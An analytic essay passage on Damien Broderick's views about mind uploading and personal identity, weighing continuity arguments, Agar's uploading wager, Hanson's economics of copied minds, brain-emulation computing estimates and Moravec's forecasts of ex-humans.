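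Broderick's best answer is probably the one Chalmers recommends to pessimists, that the person survives because of the intermediate stages. During a slow replacement, old and new neurons signal to one another and run one mind together, which never happens during a scan. This also suggests a non-arbitrary speed limit: a replacement is too fast if it finishes before the old and new parts have time to affect each other. Even at a million neurons a second, they work side by side for most of a day. Broderick didn't propose this limit, and it would be imprecise, but it would let him keep his exception and still refuse the pod. It would not cover a crystal that only mirrors the brain.

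### Sleep, coma and half a brain

Miriam English thought that the continuity that people were defending did not exist. She wrote in July 2001 that we live in short, daily bursts, losing consciousness every night, during surgery or after drinking too much, and that memory makes us feel like one continuous person. If survival amounts to no more than this, waking from a backup is no worse than waking up in the morning.

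A member who posted as Reason answered that the body you went to sleep in provides the continuity. Blackford, later Broderick's co-editor, took Reason's side. He said the debate went "round and round in circles", that in the end we are stuck with our deepest intuitions, and that he could find no way to break the deadlock. His intuitions had grown firmer since he wrote "Lucent Carbon", a 1997 story in which he agonised over the question. He was not prepared to "jump substrate" as rapidly as most conceptions of destructive uploading require.

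Sleep poses little difficulty for Broderick, because he was relying on the continuity of brain processes, and the brain stays active during sleep. Long comas and the loss of brain tissue are harder cases. In 1996 he called waking after ten years in a coma "deeply traumatic", and losing half the brain to cancer more troubling still. He repeated both examples in 2014, adding that we still assume the same person has woken from the coma. We learn from these remarks how upsetting the cases are, but not how much interruption a person can survive.

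Chalmers considers a brain frozen shortly after death and reactivated much later. He finds it natural to say that the original person wakes up, as if from a long coma. Nothing was going on in the brain while it was frozen, so on this view physical continuity was enough by itself. In the case of Egan's crystal, continuity of process was enough by itself. If Broderick agreed about the frozen brain, he would have to say that either kind of continuity is enough, although he wrote in his 1996 post that they work "jointly". Even on this weaker view, the scanner's copy would not be the original person, because it has neither kind of continuity.

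The half-brain case is a bigger problem for Broderick. Wiley and Koene point out that when a patient loses a hemisphere to surgery, doctors and family say that the patient survived, and nobody talks of partial survival. So half a brain is enough for a person to survive. If surgeons moved each of your hemispheres into a separate body, two people would wake up, each with an unbroken physical and mental history leading back to you. Broderick could not call one the original and the other a copy. Continuity was supposed to explain why he is one particular person and his double is someone else, but it can't explain that here. He would need either a further rule that forbids branching or something like Parfit's answer, in which you survive as both.

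Blackford was right that the disagreement runs deep. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives teleportation into new matter, while 31 per cent thought it was death. Among those with a psychological theory of identity, 67 per cent said survival and 22 per cent death. Among those with a biological theory, 12 per cent said survival and 70 per cent death. On the list, Newstrom said in May 2001 that this was a frequently asked question without an agreed answer, since each side found its own answer obvious. Eugene Leitl found this "disconcerting" for a problem he thought could be stated formally. By November Broderick was suggesting that they drop the subject because it became tiresome so quickly.

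### Moving an upload

Reason had added that an uploaded person's body would be the particular memory hardware it was running on, and joked about killing an upload with "mv", the Unix command that moves a file. To move a file to another disk, the command copies it and then deletes the original. An upload who agreed with Reason should therefore fear the command as much as Broderick feared the injection.

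A few weeks earlier, Hal Finney had asked Broderick whether he would share this fear if he were an upload. Broderick said it would depend on how the move felt from the inside, but we already know how it would feel. The program would resume with all its memories and report that it was fine, whether or not its predecessor had died. Broderick made this point six months later about agents restored from backups.

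His comparison with his own flat vision has a similar weakness. He mentioned that Chalmers had gained depth perception and described how the world grew richer and thicker. But nobody doubts that Chalmers was the same man before and after. Experience could show him what seeing depth was like because he was there to have it, whereas Finney was asking whether the upload will be there.

The method of transfer matters more than how it feels. One system might move a running mind piece by piece, with the two computers exchanging signals until the old one had nothing left to do. Another might halt the program, copy it, start the copy and wipe the original. By the standard that explains Broderick's exception, an upload could accept the first method and still dread the second.

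Finney expected the dread to disappear. He argued that if machines could move minds but never multiply them, agents who valued their successors as their own future selves would have more options and better chances of survival. One reviewer of *The Spike* also expected Broderick's worry to fade once the technology became routine. Chalmers similarly predicts that once people's friends and relatives have been through gradual uploading, the belief that it kills people will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". These are all plausible forecasts of what people will believe, but only Finney held that there was nothing further to find out, because he judged a belief about identity by whether its holders survived.

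### The dying patient

In his introduction to Blackford and Broderick, Broderick imagines that you are dying of an incurable disorder. Someone offers you a young body, grown from your stem cells and imprinted with your memories, or a robot equivalent, or an emulation on a very fast computer. He asks whether you would really rather just die. He adds that a lingering death may destroy too many brain cells for a good scan, so the best time to accept might be while you are still fairly well. He says that the answers are "not at all self-evident".

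The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who wrote a chapter for the same collection, had already treated uploading as a bet in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011). The futurist Kurzweil thinks that computers will be conscious, and Searle thinks that they can't be. If you refuse to upload, you live, with whatever improvements a biological brain can take. If you upload and Kurzweil is right, you get a longer and far more intelligent life. If you upload and Searle is right, you die. Agar argues that even someone who is 80 per cent sure that Kurzweil is right should refuse.

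Part of his reason is that enormous benefits are worth less to us than their size suggests. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the average winnings are the same. He also expects that by the time anyone can upload, medicine will be adding years to people's lives faster than they use them up, so those who refuse will have a great deal to lose.

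The bet can be put in symbols. Let *p* be the chance that you survive as a conscious upload, *U* the value of that life to you, and *B* the value of the life you would be giving up. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet when

*pU* > *B*

With *p* at 0.8, the uploaded life has to be worth more than 1.25 times the biological one for uploading to be rational. Agar doubts it would be, and suspects it might even be worse, since a radically enhanced parent might stop caring about their children. His claim that less than 20 per cent doubt would be enough to make uploading irrational is harder to defend. At 99 per cent confidence, a life only slightly better than the one you have would justify the risk.

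For someone with days to live, *B* is close to zero and almost any chance is worth taking. Agar concedes that uploading could then be rational, though he thinks few candidates will be in this position. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, argues more forcefully for accepting, and calls refusing to upload a "tragic miscalculation". His example is a patient with an aneurysm that is about to burst and is too deep for ordinary surgery, whose doctor suggests an untested operation. But clipping an aneurysm repairs the brain a patient already has, so someone who believes in continuity can agree to the operation and still refuse the scan.

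Agar doubts that an upload would be conscious, but assumes that a conscious upload would be you. Broderick was fairly confident that it would be conscious, but doubted that it would be you. The calculation works the same way for either doubt, so someone who shares Broderick's view but isn't certain of it should still accept the offer on their deathbed. If the scan has to happen early, *B* includes some good months or years, and the offer becomes much less attractive.

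Even someone certain that the upload would be another person might accept the offer. Goldwater, whose paper opens with a similar offer to a dying person, notes that a mere clone could still be worth having, for instance to look after the people you love. This makes it easier to reconcile what Broderick wrote in 2014 with his refusal in 1996. He was healthy when he refused the lethal injection, whereas the dying patient has very little left to give up.

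## Uploads and machine descendants in Broderick's forecasts

The dying patient has a choice only once somebody has built the scanner, which Broderick guessed would take until 2040 or 2050. He gave those dates in "Tearing Toward the Spike", a talk from 2000 that he published in 2001, and kept them when he reprinted the passage in *Racing toward the spike* (Broderick, 2004).

### Uploading as a route to the Spike

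In the talk, uploading is one of several routes to the Spike. People first link their brains to machines, then some copy themselves into computers and run there, and eventually the copies start to change. Broderick thought the speed of this migration would depend on the cost of moving a person in and keeping them running. An uploaded person would be binary code, "however complicated", and might find it easier than we do to rewrite that code or link directly with other uploads and AIs. Broderick wrote that this looked "like a recipe for a Spike" to him.

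Broderick also doubted that uploads would retain "the same apparent continuity we fleshly humans prize". In 1996 he had refused to trade that continuity for a hundred copies of himself. He could consistently believe that the scanner would kill him and that whoever woke up in the computer would soon stop caring about continuity.

Broderick thought uploading would have to wait until 2040 or 2050 if it required "true AI-level machines" and perhaps medical nanotechnology, meaning devices small enough to scan a brain synapse by synapse. If he meant machines that can already think, uploading becomes less important as a route to superhuman intelligence, because by his own argument such machines would soon improve themselves beyond human ability, with or without uploads.

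Moravec's dates for human-level machines were similar or slightly earlier. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. According to Platt's 1995 *Wired* interview, *Superhumanism*, he thought that by around 2040 people would do no job better than robots. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article on his book *Robot*, gives 2040 for machines with human intelligence and 2050 for machines that surpass us physically and mentally. Moravec admitted to Platt that he had been wrong in the 1970s, when he thought that an array of cheap microcomputers might match a human by the mid-1980s.

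### What a copy would earn

Broderick relied on the economist Robin Hanson for the economics of uploading. Hanson thought that cheap copying would leave the typical copy with an income near subsistence. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that people learn to copy brains before they learn to write intelligent programs. This could happen because copying doesn't require much understanding. A programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without knowing how the software works, and engineers might be able to copy a brain the same way if they had good models of its small parts.

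In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. The copy will start with her skills but none of her possessions, and the money for its hardware may be a loan that it has to repay. She agrees if she expects it to earn enough to find life worth living. Other uploads reason in the same way, and each new copy competes for the same work. Copying continues until

*w*(*N*) = *m*

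where *w*(*N*) is the wage when *N* lawyers are working, and *m* is the lowest income at which some upload is still willing to make a copy, loan repayments included.

Suppose that 1,000 lawyers earn $100,000 each, and that the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. One of them is an upload whose copies are content with $10,000 a year. She can keep copying herself until there are 100,000 lawyers and the wage has fallen to $10,000. The lawyers' combined income has then risen from $100 million to $1 billion, but each earns a tenth as much as before. Those who need more than $10,000 leave the profession, and nearly all who remain are her copies.

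A few willing uploads are enough, even if most dislike the idea. Hanson expects most uploads eventually to be minds that value life even when it is hard or short. Broderick also quotes Hanson's advice to the ambitious to limit their copying and let their savings grow. This could make a few uploads extremely rich, but it wouldn't raise the income of the typical copy, who descends from someone who didn't follow the advice.

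Hanson mentions several things that could slow the process. Uploads need time to learn new jobs, a large family of identical workers may lack creativity, some families might limit their numbers to keep their prices up, and governments could ban copying. The argument is strong where copying is cheap and legal and the work is standardised.

Hanson's scenario doesn't depend on who is right about identity. The lawyer in it asks whether her copy would be glad to exist, much as a parent might ask about a child, and she can answer without deciding whether the copy would be her. But the scenario assumes that human minds are still worth hiring, and Hanson himself says there would be hardly any point in working if people had loyal AIs as capable as they are.

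### Forty minutes for one second

Broderick made a more explicit estimate in his introduction to Blackford and Broderick. Scientists had used Japan's K supercomputer to simulate 1 per cent of a human brain's activity for one second, and the calculation took 40 minutes. Forty minutes is 2,400 seconds, and a whole brain is 100 times as much work, so the computer was too slow by a factor of

2,400 × 100 = 240,000

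Broderick rounds this to a quarter of a million, which is about 18 doublings (2 to the power of 18 is roughly 262,000). At 18 months per doubling, that takes 27 years, which he rounds up to "perhaps 30". A suitable machine would therefore arrive in the early 2040s, close to the guess he made in 2000. If computers double in power only every two years, the wait is about 36 years.

The K computer ran at 10 petaflops, or 10^16 calculations a second, so 240,000 of them would manage 2.4 × 10^21. Four pages later in the same introduction, Broderick gives a much lower figure for the brain, perhaps 10^17. On that figure, the fastest supercomputer of 2013, which he says ran at some 50 petaflops, could already do half as many calculations a second as the brain.

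Moravec's numbers are lower still. He estimated 10^13 instructions a second in *Mind Children*, and in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he raised this to 10^14, which he called "a risky extrapolation". The K-based figure is 24 million times larger, a gap that would take about 37 years to close if computing power doubled every 18 months. Moravec estimated how much computing a well-written program would need to do the brain's job, judging by programs that do the job of the retina, whereas the scientists in Japan were simulating nerve cells. Moravec's figure is the better guide to when a robot might be as clever as a person, but an upload has to reproduce a particular person's brain, and nobody knows how much of its detail can be left out.

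Broderick's estimate covers only processing speed. A fast enough computer would still need a scan of somebody's brain, a working model of each kind of cell, and rules for how the connections change as the person learns. He quoted one neuroscientist who expected computers to represent the whole brain, down to individual nerve cells and synapses, within a decade. That forecast was not far off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations that approach the size of a human brain, though with simplified biology. According to the report, the main hardware limits at this scale are now memory and the speed of connections between processors. Data is the greater problem, since researchers rarely have both a wiring diagram and recordings of activity from the same animal.

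### Flies and people

By 2025 researchers had mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, but nobody had recorded every impulse in over 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping a neuron at about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

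In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron fires when the signals it receives add up to more than a threshold. The connections never change, so the fly cannot form memories, and neither could a person uploaded in this way.

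Work on humans is at an earlier stage. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a five-year plan to collect data for a model of the human brain, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) defines a full digital twin as one that would recreate an individual's brain and go on learning as the original did. Broderick's date of 2040 now looks very early for that, and a great deal would have to go right to achieve it by 2050.

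To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them. If uploading grows out of this work, it will be the destructive scan that Broderick refused, with no period in which old and new neurons run one mind together.

Artificial intelligence has advanced much faster. In 2014 Broderick expected machines to reach and pass the highest human abilities in 25 to 100 years, or 2039 at the earliest. By late 2026 AI systems built without scanning a brain were already doing expert work in mathematics, programming and research. This makes Hanson's scenario, in which uploads come first, unlikely. The first uploads will probably have to compete with AIs as well as with one another.

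These AIs also make one of Moravec's routes look more practical, in which a computer studies its wearer for decades and then takes over. Zanichelli and colleagues would call the result a simulation, because it matches a person's outputs without reproducing the causes inside the brain. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would probably invent a memory if asked about a part of childhood the diary never mentions. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

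### Exes

Moravec had thought about uploads among AIs since the early 1990s. His best-known name for such beings is "Exes". When he coined the word in 1993, he applied it to two kinds of being, one of which had never been human. But Blackford, in the second introduction to Blackford and Broderick, explains "Exes" as ex-humans, and Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, similarly calls them "post-biological humans". The publisher's description of *Robot* (Moravec 1999) uses "ex humans" for descendants who upload themselves.

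In Moravec's account, robot companies do all the work on Earth and pay taxes that support everyone else. People may improve their bodies within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to go further must give up their legal standing as a human, including their vote, their income and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space. These ex-humans live alongside ex-companies, which are space divisions left without owners or customers after their firms failed on Earth. Both kinds redesign themselves as they like and trade designs, until it is hard to tell which began as people. Any that fall behind their neighbours are "likely to be eaten", and Moravec warns that this may be the usual fate of humans who leave Earth too late.

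He suggests that voters might let emigrants reduce their risk by copying themselves. One copy, altered to prefer staying, would remain on Earth while a bolder copy left. The emigrant would get both lives if Moravec is right about identity, though Broderick would say at most one.

Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) is less optimistic about uploads. He imagines a universe largely converted into computers, where minds earn their memory space and processing time by trading. Uploaded humans do badly there because they need simulated bodies to stay sane and have to turn all data into something they can see or touch. Moravec compares them to someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

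He estimates that a human mind needs 10^15 bits of storage and that its simulated body and surroundings need 1,000 times as much. If storage were the main expense, this handicap would make an upload cost about 1,000 times as much to run as an equally clever AI with no body. In Hanson's terms, competition would then push wages down to what it costs to run the AI, far below what the upload needs.

Uploads could respond by economising. They would first drop the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret its senses. Then they would replace some of their inner mental processes with better programs bought from the AIs, one after another, until the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

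This resembles the robot surgeon's procedure, except that the new parts do a different job from the old ones. Moravec allowed any rewriting of a mind that was mathematically equivalent to the original. These changes are not equivalent, so by his test the person gradually disappears. But most of the mind keeps running through each replacement, which preserves continuity in Broderick's sense. He would have to say that the person has survived as something inhuman, and if so, there is more to want from uploading than survival.

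Moravec was cheerful about this. He told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us" and might one day resurrect us in simulations. Broderick had already rejected that kind of resurrection when Tipler proposed it.

### Four kinds of mind

Broderick's introduction to Blackford and Broderick divides the coming population into four groups:

1. people in their original bodies;
2. uploaded people, "who are copies of dead humans";
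3. minds that AI programmers build from scratch;
4. living people with enhancements, who are connected to the network at least some of the time.

Broderick calls the question of identity unsettled, but a few lines later he describes the humans in the second group as dead, which implies that he thinks the uploads are not those humans.

Broderick warns that competition is "fiercest between relatives". We don't usually fight birds or bees for living space, but our ancestors wiped out the other hominins that lived much as they did, and chimpanzees and bonobos survive only because we let them. He expects AIs, uploads and ordinary people all to face the same pressure.

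Related species compete because they need the same things. An upload has no use for farmland, but it does compete with living people for jobs and with AIs for hardware and energy. Its closest competitors would be other copies of the same person, because they have the same skills. Hanson's lawyers face this competition, although Hanson thinks some families of copies might be very loyal to one another.

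The four groups may not stay separate for long either. In 2000 Broderick expected uploads to link up with AIs, much as Moravec's Exes lose track of their origins. In his novel *Transcension* (2002), the mind of a lawyer who has been killed becomes the source for an artificial intelligence called Aleph. Aleph fits none of the groups neatly, since it is neither simply an upload nor an AI built from scratch.

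### Satisfied customers

Broderick called the identity question moot in one sense, because people who believe they will survive uploading will buy it as soon as they can. This is a sound prediction about the market. People can buy uploading before anyone settles the philosophy, and most uploads would at first believe they had survived, since they would have their buyers' memories and opinions.

But if Broderick was right about identity, a destructive scan would kill the customer, and the market could never reveal this. The dead could not complain, and the copies would report being satisfied because they would remember paying for the service and waking up well.

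He assumed that copies would have no regrets, but a person can believe in advance that a copy would be them and still feel differently on finding that they are the copy. The regrets and suicides in *Deus X* and *Permutation City*, the novels he cited against himself, illustrate this problem, though they aren't evidence of how often real copies would be unhappy. Even if suicides were frequent, uploading might still spread, because one contented upload in a thousand could make the next thousand.

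The question would also matter in court. Suppose Hanson's lawyer borrows money to make a copy, which must then repay the loan. If the copy is the same person, she is repaying her own debt, but if Broderick was right, the lawyer has created someone else who is already in debt. A judge would have to decide which is true, and would face a similar choice over whether a clinic that destroys a brain has treated a patient or killed one.

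### Is it worth imagining?

Yudkowsky thought much of this effort was wasted. In his 1997 review he complained that Broderick was "*still* trying to write about Life After Singularity in human terms". He said that we can't work out what such a life would be like and don't need to, and that we should leave it to our future selves and concentrate on getting there. In his view, no amount of careful thought about being an upload would let anyone "sneak up on the Singularity".

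Broderick believed that nobody living before the Spike could say what a superhuman machine would do, so he could not describe uploads that had rewritten themselves and merged with AIs. He had a point about that distant future. But the first uploads would have ordinary human minds and would need money and somewhere to run, so Hanson could use standard economics to say something useful about them.

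Broderick also continued to use fiction to think about the subject. In 2012 he contributed "Terrible Angels", an essay on the singularity and science fiction, to a journal issue in which philosophers and AI researchers responded to Chalmers. Stories are poor evidence of what will happen, but they can show readers what accepting an idea would involve. "Think Like a Dinosaur" did this for Broderick by separating the copying of a person from the killing of the original.

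Yudkowsky's advice is least helpful to someone deciding whether to upload. That person has to choose beforehand, with a human brain, and leaving the choice to a future self would assume that the upload will be the same person.
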